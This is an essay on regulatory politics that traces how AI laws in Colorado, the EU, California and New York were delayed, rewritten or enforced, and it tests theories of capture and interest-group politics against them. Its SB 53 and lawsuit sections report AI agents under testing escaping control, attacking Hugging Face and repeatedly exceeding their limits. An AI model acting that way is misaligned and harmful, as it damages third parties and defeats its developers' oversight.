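A law can lose much of its force without anyone repealing it. After a governor signs a bill, officials still have to write the detailed rules, the law has to take effect, and someone has to bring the first case. Companies keep lobbying throughout, long after most voters have stopped paying attention. In Bernstein's life cycle, agencies weaken this way over decades, but some AI laws changed much faster. Colorado rewrote its main AI law before it took effect, and the European Union postponed a central part of its own. California's SB 53 took effect on time, but it did not cover the first serious incident.

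### What makes a reform last

Political scientist Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) traces what happened to American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing after they passed. Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) describes these reforms as the hardest kind to achieve, because they serve the general public without the support of powerful groups. Patashnik argues that such reforms last when they destroy the old "policy subsystem", the officials, committee members and lobbyists who together used to control policy in that area.

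When Congress deregulated the airlines, it abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, so no agency remained that could hand out protected routes. Airlines then spent heavily on new networks, and carriers that would have lost from a return to the old rules entered the market. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, by contrast, left the tax committees and their lobbyists in place. Congress soon began adding tax breaks again, and by 1993 it had raised the top rate of income tax from 28 to 39.6 per cent. Farm subsidies came back even faster. A 1996 law was supposed to phase many of them out, but prices fell two years later and Congress voted emergency payments to farmers.

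Companies can also come to defend a rule they once opposed. Melnick notes that firms that have paid to comply with an environmental rule do not want new competitors exempted from it. AI developers have little reason of this kind to defend a law that mainly requires them to publish documents, because writing a safety plan takes little investment.

Researchers disagree about how often laws build their own support. According to Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020), research on politics after enactment finds that laws create groups that organise to defend them, which makes reversal difficult. *How long do policy changes matter*, a study mainly of American state referendums, finds no evidence that policies create their own support over time. It suggests that people stop thinking about the question after the vote. If so, inattention may protect a law from repeal,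 because few people try to reopen the subject. It gives less protection against changes to a starting date or a definition, because an organised group can seek these without a public campaign.

### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers of certain AI systems, and the organisations that used them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether they got a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Most organisations using these systems had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system every year. They also had to tell people when a system was involved in a decision about them, and give anyone who received an unfavourable decision an explanation and a chance to correct the data and appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

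| Date | What happened | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the act, to start on 1 February 2026, and asks legislators to revise it first | Robert Rodriguez, its Senate sponsor; Polis had reservations |
| May 2025 | A bill to narrow the act fails, and so does a request to delay it until January 2027 | Rodriguez proposed the bill; Polis, the attorney general and other leading Democrats asked for the delay |
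| August 2025 | A special session moves the start to 30 June 2026 | Business groups and Polis, after talks on a rewrite collapsed |
| April 2026 | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sues to block the act | xAI, with the US Justice Department joining in |
| May 2026 | A new law, SB 26-189, replaces the act and starts on 1 January 2027 | Polis and a working group of business and consumer representatives |

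xAI sued on 9 April, according to Simpson in *xAI v. Bonta*, and Colorado's AI Act was replaced on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law keeps notices, explanations, corrections and human review but drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the yearly assessments. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October, but enforcement was still suspended that month because of xAI's case, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

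The companies reasonably complained that a developer and its customer could each be blamed for something only the other could have prevented. A firm that buys a hiring tool usually cannot inspect how it works, and the developer cannot see how every customer uses it. The August 2025 talks broke down over this division of responsibility. Hospitals, schools and small employers also worried about the cost and had nothing to gain from protecting AI developers. Discrimination in hiring and lending was already illegal, whatever tool a company used. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the replacement as a shift of focus from the technology to its results.

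By Carpenter and Moss's test, the delays are poor evidence of capture. Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed the act, so the industry did not have to win him over after the public lost interest. The rewrite's content is harder to defend as a correction. Legislators could have specified who owed which part of the duty of care, but they removed the duty instead. The old act required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained, while the new one relies heavily on rejected applicants suspecting that something went wrong, and a single applicant seldom sees enough decisions to notice a pattern. This loss for a dispersed group could plausibly be called weak capture, although consumer representatives took part in the negotiations.

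### The European Union

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, grade students or help the police. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

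In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking the European Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause, but on 19 November the Commission proposed one in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

The Commission justified the delay by saying that the law was not ready to apply. European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for turning its general duties into technical specifications, and several governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce it. Without the standards, a company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight meant and risk a fine if it guessed wrong. The Commission wanted the duties to begin only after it had confirmed that standards or other guidance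 were available, with latest start dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

The digital industry lobbied heavily too. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, calculated in October 2025 that the industry was spending €151 million a year to influence the EU, up from €113 million two years earlier. That total covers every digital law, so it isn't a measure of what companies spent on this delay. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to loosen its rules for American technology companies.

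The companies got part of what they wanted. In their letter, they had also asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, but those began on schedule in August 2025. The delay for high-risk systems was 16 months for most uses and 12 months for products, rather than the two years they had requested. The standards were late, so a regulator under no lobbying pressure might have proposed something similar. But companies and their consultants hold many of the seats on the committee that writes the standards. Nobody has shown that they slowed it down, but when a law depends on a technical committee's work, an industry could use the committee to delay the law with little public attention.

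In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states removed some of that danger by replacing the Commission's movable start with fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which apply whether or not the standards are finished. They also added a ban on AI tools that produce sexual images of real people without consent, which had caused a scandal that winter. As Culpepper's account of quiet and noisy politics would predict, the package postponed duties that few voters had heard of while adding a protection that many were demanding.

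### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework. OpenAI published the framework in May and promised to grade each new model on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. By September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of ignoring the framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the group found no such grades for three releases between June and September, the last of them GPT-6 Astra.

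OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the May document explained how its practices met legal requirements. According to the Midas Project, the older policy does not assess loss of control at all. If the Midas Project is right, three violations could cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Publication allowed an outsider to compare the company's promises with its conduct, but the outsider could not take the dispute to court because only the attorney general can enforce these rules. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

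Much less is known about incident reports. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. The office will begin publishing anonymised yearly information in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers reported in 2026.

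California's SB 53 did not cover the most serious known incident. In July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that neither the law's disclosure rules nor its enforcement rules applied. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener called the gap a mistake. He conceded limits of this kind to opponents in 2025, so lobbying may have helped create the gap, but that would have been before the law passed, not afterwards.

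In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. According to Melnick, regulated firms often promote the option they find least objectionable once new rules look certain. OpenAI's proposal fits that description, though the company may also have learned from the attack on Hugging Face. The proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That includes the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not a case in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems.

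CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047. On 18 November, his office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

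### What California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on

Two days before that announcement, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older laws rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law lets officials act against something that endangers a whole community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from.

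The older laws offer him stronger remedies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and surrender any profits from them. He could seek only fines under SB 53's transparency rules. But the fines under the Unfair Competition Law are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53.

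The complaint also shows that the state had learned little from SB 53's reporting system. Only after Bonta had opened an investigation and served a subpoena did OpenAI tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing him even after the subpoena. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

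None of this looks like industry capturing the law after it was enacted. The narrow definition was a flaw that officials and even OpenAI wanted to correct, and California was making its rules stricter. But 2026 did not test how well SB 53 works without public attention, because the attack brought attention back before the law was a year old. A better test will come in a year without a scandal, when a developer quietly weakens its framework and the attorney general has other priorities.

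### Designs that help a law survive neglect

American environmental laws show how legislators can prepare for years when public attention has moved on. When Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, it expected later administrations to lose enthusiasm for the law. Richard Nixon's administration soon did, and according to Melnick, it pressed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to go slowly. Congressional committees held hearings on the delay, and environmental groups filed a large number of lawsuits and won many of them.

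Several parts of the law worked together to make the lawsuits possible. Because the law set a fixed deadline, a judge only had to decide whether the agency had issued a rule by that date. Citizens had the right to sue, so a group could bring a case without the government's permission. When a group won, it recovered legal fees that helped pay for its next case. A private right to sue partly solves Olson's problem, because one determined organisation can enforce a rule for millions of people who contribute nothing.

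Congress also oversaw the EPA directly. Agency officials appeared before its committees between 50 and 100 times a year in the 1970s and 1980s. Russell Train, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s, recalled that Senator Edmund Muskie's staff rarely went many days without calling to tell him what he had done wrong. Thousands of EPA employees depended on the agency's programmes for their careers, and they proposed new rules as well as enforcing old ones. In Patashnik's terms, the environmental laws had created a new policy subsystem, with its own officials, lawyers and committees.

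Even so, the EPA and then Congress postponed the 1975 deadline for cleaner cars several times. Melnick adds that legislators from the opposing party liked unrealistic deadlines because they could hold hearings when an administration missed them. Detailed rules would also become outdated faster in AI than in pollution control. AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, argues for starting with transparency because the technology changes too quickly for prescriptive rules.

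The AI laws contain some of these protections.

| Design | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Colorado's 2026 law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | In force since January 2026 | Starts in January 2027 | Starts in January 2027, after two postponements | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Private right to sue | Only for employees punished for reporting a danger | No | No | No general right, but anyone may complain to a regulator |
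| Public reporting | Safety plans, model reports and yearly incident information | Safety plans and model reports | Notices to the people affected | Public database of high-risk systems |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No | Yes, under a general EU law |
| Agency with its own staff and money | No | Yes, with fees from developers | No | A central AI Office and national authorities |

Starting dates in a statute proved to be a weak protection because legislators can change them. Colorado and the EU both set firm dates and then moved them. Some environmental deadlines, by contrast, required an agency to act, and outside groups could go to court if it didn't. None of the AI laws in the table gives the public a comparable power.

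Whistleblower protection matters more in AI than it did in air pollution, because outsiders can measure the air beside a factory but cannot observe what a model does during testing. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. A company that monitors its models badly will have few incidents to report, however strict the deadline, and an employee who knows the monitoring is poor may be the only source of a warning.

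Public reporting costs little, but somebody has to read what the companies publish. The Midas Project did so in 2026, although it could not sue. Doing this every year requires a steady income. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state. The team that wrote their paper, *Trust but Verify*, for the Carnegie Endowment included a leader of Newsom's expert group.

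New York has come closest to Patashnik's remedy. The RAISE Act's new office will always have a reason to request information and propose rules, and developers must pay its operating costs, so legislators cannot weaken it as easily by cutting its budget. But this also means the office will deal mostly with the few companies that fund it. The RAISE Act gives New Yorkers no right to sue the office for inaction, as citizens' groups could under the environmental laws, so they will depend on the legislature to notice if the office grows too close to those companies.

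## Does Wilson's typology explain these outcomes better than other theories?

California and New York have each passed a safety law for frontier developers, although Wilson's typology implies that such laws should be hard to pass. Congress has not passed a federal ban on state AI laws, which looked easier under the same typology.

The typology never had much systematic evidence behind it. Wilson developed it in a book of studies on nine regulatory programmes, and DeLong notes in his review that Wilson admitted picking the agencies "by no particular plan". Wilson did not claim that the typology explained everything, and he thought a single explanation of regulatory politics would be about as helpful as a single explanation of disease.

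### Who pays is part of the fight

In *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, Charles Cameron keeps Wilson's names for the four kinds of politics but makes them depend on whether each side is organised, meaning that it understands its interests, has a practical programme and can reward or punish politicians. Wilson explains the politics of a policy by who gains and who loses from it, but Cameron objects that politics itself decides this, so it cannot be an independent cause.

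The AI bills support his objection because bargaining over them changed who would gain or pay. Adding CalCompute to SB 1047 gave university researchers something to gain, and raising SB 53's revenue threshold freed smaller developers from most of the cost.

A defender of Wilson could reply that a bill's text determines its category once it comes to a vote, so we should classify each version separately. The typology would then still explain how people react to a text, but not how the text came to be written that way, and the companies won most of their concessions on SB 53 and the RAISE Act by changing the text. But Cameron's alternative has a similar weakness, because politics also produces organisation. Leading the Future and Public First, for example, exist because of the fights over AI laws.

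Cameron also guesses that client policies pass most often, followed by interest-group policies, and that proposals with unorganised supporters do much worse. He acknowledges that he has no data for this ranking. The AI results are almost the reverse, although there are few of them and the supporters of safety laws did organise.

Gustavsson pointed out in 1980 that a policy's category also depends on what it is compared with. His example was a cut in a Swedish marginal tax rate from 65 to 60 per cent for people in one income band. Compared with existing law, the cut benefits those few people at the expense of everyone else. Compared with having no income tax, a 60 per cent rate still takes money from them for the benefit of everyone else. The FRONTIER Act is ambiguous in the same way. It would free companies from some state duties, which looks like client politics, but it would also impose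 duties that no federal law now contains, which looks like entrepreneurial politics.

This ambiguity makes it easy to fit the typology to an outcome after the fact. If a safety bill passes, someone can cite the unions and companies that supported it and classify the contest as interest-group politics. If the bill fails, the same person can cite the unorganised public and classify the contest as entrepreneurial politics.

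### When nobody knows who will gain or pay

Peter Schuck asked what happens when nobody knows how costs and benefits will be distributed, as is common. This is nearly always the case in AI policy. The benefit of a frontier safety law, for example, depends on the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, and experts disagree widely about that chance.

One reply is that Wilson's categories rest on what people believe about costs and benefits, which we can learn before a vote from polls, letters and testimony. This works fairly well for companies, which can at least estimate what compliance would cost and lobby against it. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Frey and Presidente's finding that the EU's main privacy law reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1 per cent and hurt smaller firms most. None of the research it reviews measured the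 benefit to people's privacy, and nobody lobbies for benefits that don't appear in any accounts.

The reply fails for the public, because the rival polls on SB 1047 suggested that most Californians had no settled belief about who would bear the bill's costs until campaigners gave them one. We can use Wilson's categories to predict what each side will try to make voters believe but not, in a case like this, which side will succeed.

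### What one would have predicted beforehand

The table uses fixed rules to make relabelling harder. It compares each proposal with the law in force at the time of the decision and counts only gains and losses that follow directly from the text. It does not take into account who later campaigned.

| Proposal | Direct stakes | Category | What one would have expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
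| SB 1047 | Safety for everyone; duties for a few developers | Entrepreneurial | A long fight with the industry, probably ending in defeat | Passed the legislature easily; vetoed |
| SB 53 | As above, with lighter duties | Entrepreneurial | Defeat, unless a scandal roused the public | Became law without a scandal |
| RAISE Act | Much like SB 1047 | Entrepreneurial | Defeat, unless a scandal roused the public | Became law after the governor removed its strictest parts |
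| Ban on state AI laws | Relief for developers; lost powers for state officials and lost protection for residents | Interest-group | Both sides organise, and neither settles the matter for good | Failed twice in 2025; still in dispute |
| Local limits on data centers | Protection for neighbours; lost projects for developers | Interest-group | A close contest in most towns | The restrictive side won 40 of 41 votes |

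The typology did best on preemption, but only because the rules require us to count state officials. Someone reading the moratorium in May 2025 could easily have considered only companies and residents, classified it as client politics and predicted that it would pass quietly.

Wilson's typology was least accurate about how Wiener won. Wilson expected the author of a bill with diffuse benefits and concentrated costs to resist compromise, but Wiener accepted almost every amendment that might get the bill signed. He got his law in the year when the bill was least morally dramatic.

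### Structural power

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" in market economies. Companies decide how much to invest and how many people to hire, and a government cannot simply order them to do more. If investment falls, people lose their jobs, tax revenue drops and voters blame the politicians in office. Officials know this, so they avoid policies that might discourage investment or hiring, even when no company has lobbied them.

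California's budget shows how much a state can have at stake. Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025) reports that the richest 1 per cent pay nearly half of the state's personal income tax, and that gains such as the rise in AI stocks were adding about $11 billion to tax collections. CalMatters (2026) reports that tax withheld on stock pay at some of the largest technology companies made up about a tenth of all income tax withholding in 2025. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) forecasts a $2 billion deficit for that year, but warns that a stock market crash would cause annual deficits of more than $30 billion.

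Structural power is difficult to prove, because a governor who avoids upsetting companies leaves no record of it. One test is whether rules become lighter as a state grows more dependent on those companies. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, California's income tax collections grew at twice their historical rate over the last three fiscal years, largely because of the stock market. Over roughly the same period, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then signed SB 53, and then ordered further safety rules. Dependence may have limited how strict the rules could be, since a duty to publish documents poses little threat to share prices, but it does not explain why the rules became stricter.

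The companies also spelled out the danger to politicians. OpenAI warned that SB 1047 might make businesses leave the state (Fortune, 2024). *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS* (Wong, 2025) describes technology companies telling California's politicians that they would leave if the state restricted AI. Some politicians then weakened or dropped their proposals, which activists took as a sign that the threat had worked. Such threats are lobbying, so they are not evidence of Lindblom's silent mechanism, but they would have little effect in a state that did not need the companies.

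### Partisanship

If legislators follow their parties, it hardly matters who gains from a bill and who loses. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined how far legislators followed their parties on early AI laws. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. They also studied the debates over AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

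Sixty-five per cent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Republicans also considered it much more important to listen to private companies.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who testifies, and which older policy area the issue joins. In Idaho, a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free from bias. It passed unanimously after its sponsor removed that requirement and kept only the duty to let the public inspect how the software worked. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on racial discrimination in insurance pricing set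 insurers against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified for a bill to limit facial recognition, and it won some Republican support.

A concentrated interest also backed Idaho's law. A trade association of bail insurers helped draft the bill because the software could reduce the number of defendants who needed bail. Wilson's typology can explain that alliance better than party loyalty can.

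Only about 2 per cent of the legislators responded to the survey, none of them from California, and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. The case studies cover only bills that passed, so they cannot show how often partisanship stops a bill from passing. All of this evidence dates from before most legislators had heard of frontier models.

Partisanship explains little about the later fights. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after a Democratic legislature passed it, and another Democratic governor rewrote the RAISE Act. The moratorium on state laws needed only a simple majority in a Senate with 53 Republicans, so a vote along party lines would have saved it.

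The finding about policy tools is more useful, because disclosure was the kind of mild measure the parties had agreed on in Idaho and Illinois. Even so, SB 53 received one vote fewer in California's Senate than SB 1047 had. The opponent its supporters most needed to win over was a Democratic governor. Jacobson and colleagues also thought the opportunity for bipartisan AI laws was closing. It had not closed for laws on catastrophic risk by late 2026, when the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act each had sponsors from both parties.

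### Ideas and expert disagreement

Wilson himself thought ideas mattered. According to DeLong, Wilson wrote that an agency's choices depend partly on what its leaders learned in college a decade or two earlier. DeLong added that a theory can change the politics it describes once enough people believe it, as the theory of capture did in the 1960s and 1970s. Something similar has happened with AI, where opponents of safety laws accuse large companies of capture and supporters respond by exempting small companies.

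Expert disagreement is one simple explanation for the outcomes of the two California bills. Kohler and Klaus note that SB 1047 exposed divisions within the AI community. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it and Fei-Fei Li opposed it, so Newsom could have cited a prominent scientist in defense of either decision. By the time SB 53 reached him, Li and her two colleagues had recommended disclosure, and he signed the bill.

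The order of events fits this account, but Newsom chose the experts himself after the veto. Cameron's objection applies here too, because politics helped produce the agreement that supposedly explains the law. Agreement on disclosure also left open what companies should have to disclose and how large the fines should be.

Newsom's beliefs are hard to separate from California's dependence on the industry, because a governor who believes that rules slow down invention will reject much the same bills as one who is afraid of losing tax revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quotes Lorena Gonzalez, the head of the state's labour federation, as saying that "his favorite word is 'innovation.'" It describes Newsom as wanting to preserve the state's lead in technology while protecting people from harm.

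### Do money and organisation usually win?

Olson's logic and Wilson's typology both imply that organised groups have an advantage in lawmaking. In Washington, business and professional groups outnumber groups representing the public. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* cites a 2006 directory of nearly 14,000 organised interests there. Corporations and trade and professional associations made up about 52 per cent of them, public interest groups 4 per cent and unions 1 per cent.

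*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on Stigler and Peltzman to argue that large technology companies are "ideally situated" to obtain laws that benefit them. The best evidence on whether such advantages lead to victory comes from Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They drew a random sample of 98 issues on which groups lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2002, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change on about 60 per cent of the issues. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won only about half the time, while the side with more high-ranking allies in government won nearly four times in five.

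Money had little visible effect partly because rich and poor groups were often on the same side. Existing policy also reflected earlier lobbying victories, so a wealthy group might spend heavily just to keep what it had. The sample includes only issues that somebody was already lobbying on, so it cannot show how often a public problem never becomes an issue because nobody organises around it, which was Olson's main concern.

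Paul Burstein avoided that gap in *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014) by taking a random sample of 60 policy proposals before Congress in 1989 and 1990, instead of sampling lobbying campaigns. Most of the proposals failed, many attracted no public campaigning that he could find, and no tactic reliably predicted success. But he measured campaigning from newspapers and other public accounts, so he would have missed most private lobbying. Cameron adds that groups choose tactics to suit their opponents, so a tactic might not predict success even if it was the right choice each time.

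Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the public's influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared 1,779 survey questions about proposed national policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, with what the government did in the following four years. They estimated the views of people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. Middle-income opinion had almost no effect once they controlled for affluent opinion and interest-group positions. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45 per cent of those that four in five supported.

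Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 questions where majorities of the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* to argue that the original test tends to understate the influence of middle-income Americans. Gilens and Page answer this kind of criticism by saying that people who win only when the rich agree with them are lucky, not powerful. The critics' figures do not refute that answer, but they make it hard to say that ordinary opinion has no effect.

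None of these studies is well suited to measuring what happened to the AI safety bills. Gilens and Page mainly recorded whether the government adopted a policy. By that measure, the final RAISE Act would look like a victory for the public, even though the governor had removed its ban on releasing dangerous models.

### How the theories compare

Baumgartner's and Burstein's results suggest a simple rival theory, that any proposal will fail. The table includes it as a benchmark. "Yes" means someone applying a theory beforehand would have expected both the result and roughly how it came about. "Partly" means the theory gets only one of these right, or an important part of one.

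| Case | Wilson's typology | Structural power | Partisanship | Ideas and experts | Most proposals fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| SB 53 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Preemption | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Data center votes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |

Wilson's typology explains more of the five cases than any other theory in the table, and it is the only one that never fails completely. But it is also the hardest to prove wrong. Under the typology, a bill in entrepreneurial politics usually fails but may pass if someone fights hard enough for it, so almost any result fits to some extent. Structural power gives more precise predictions and explains Newsom's veto better. The cases are also not independent tests, because SB 53 grew out of SB 1047 and New York copied SB 53.

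The entries for SB 53 and the RAISE Act in Wilson's column are generous to his theory. Both laws needed a persistent policy entrepreneur, as he would have expected, but neither entrepreneur won by rousing the public against a villain. Someone judging the theory only by how well it predicts results could fairly change both entries to "no".

New York fits Lindblom's theory of structural power poorly. The state depends much more on finance than on frontier developers, so Hochul had less to lose than Newsom by antagonising those developers. She still cut the RAISE Act back almost to the level of California's law. The theory correctly suggests a mild law, but the lobbying, the approaching deadline and the availability of a text another governor had signed explain her choice more directly.

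The benchmark correctly predicts the outcome on preemption without any information about who would gain or lose. Wilson's typology also explains who would oppose preemption, including Republican governors whom a party-based prediction would have counted as supporters. It explains less about why the final Senate vote was so lopsided.

Lindblom's theory is about officials, who expect voters to blame them for a weak economy, so it does not conflict with towns voting against data centers that would have brought investment and tax revenue. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned land for data centers, as he would have predicted. Voters, who did not have to balance the city's budget, overturned the decision.
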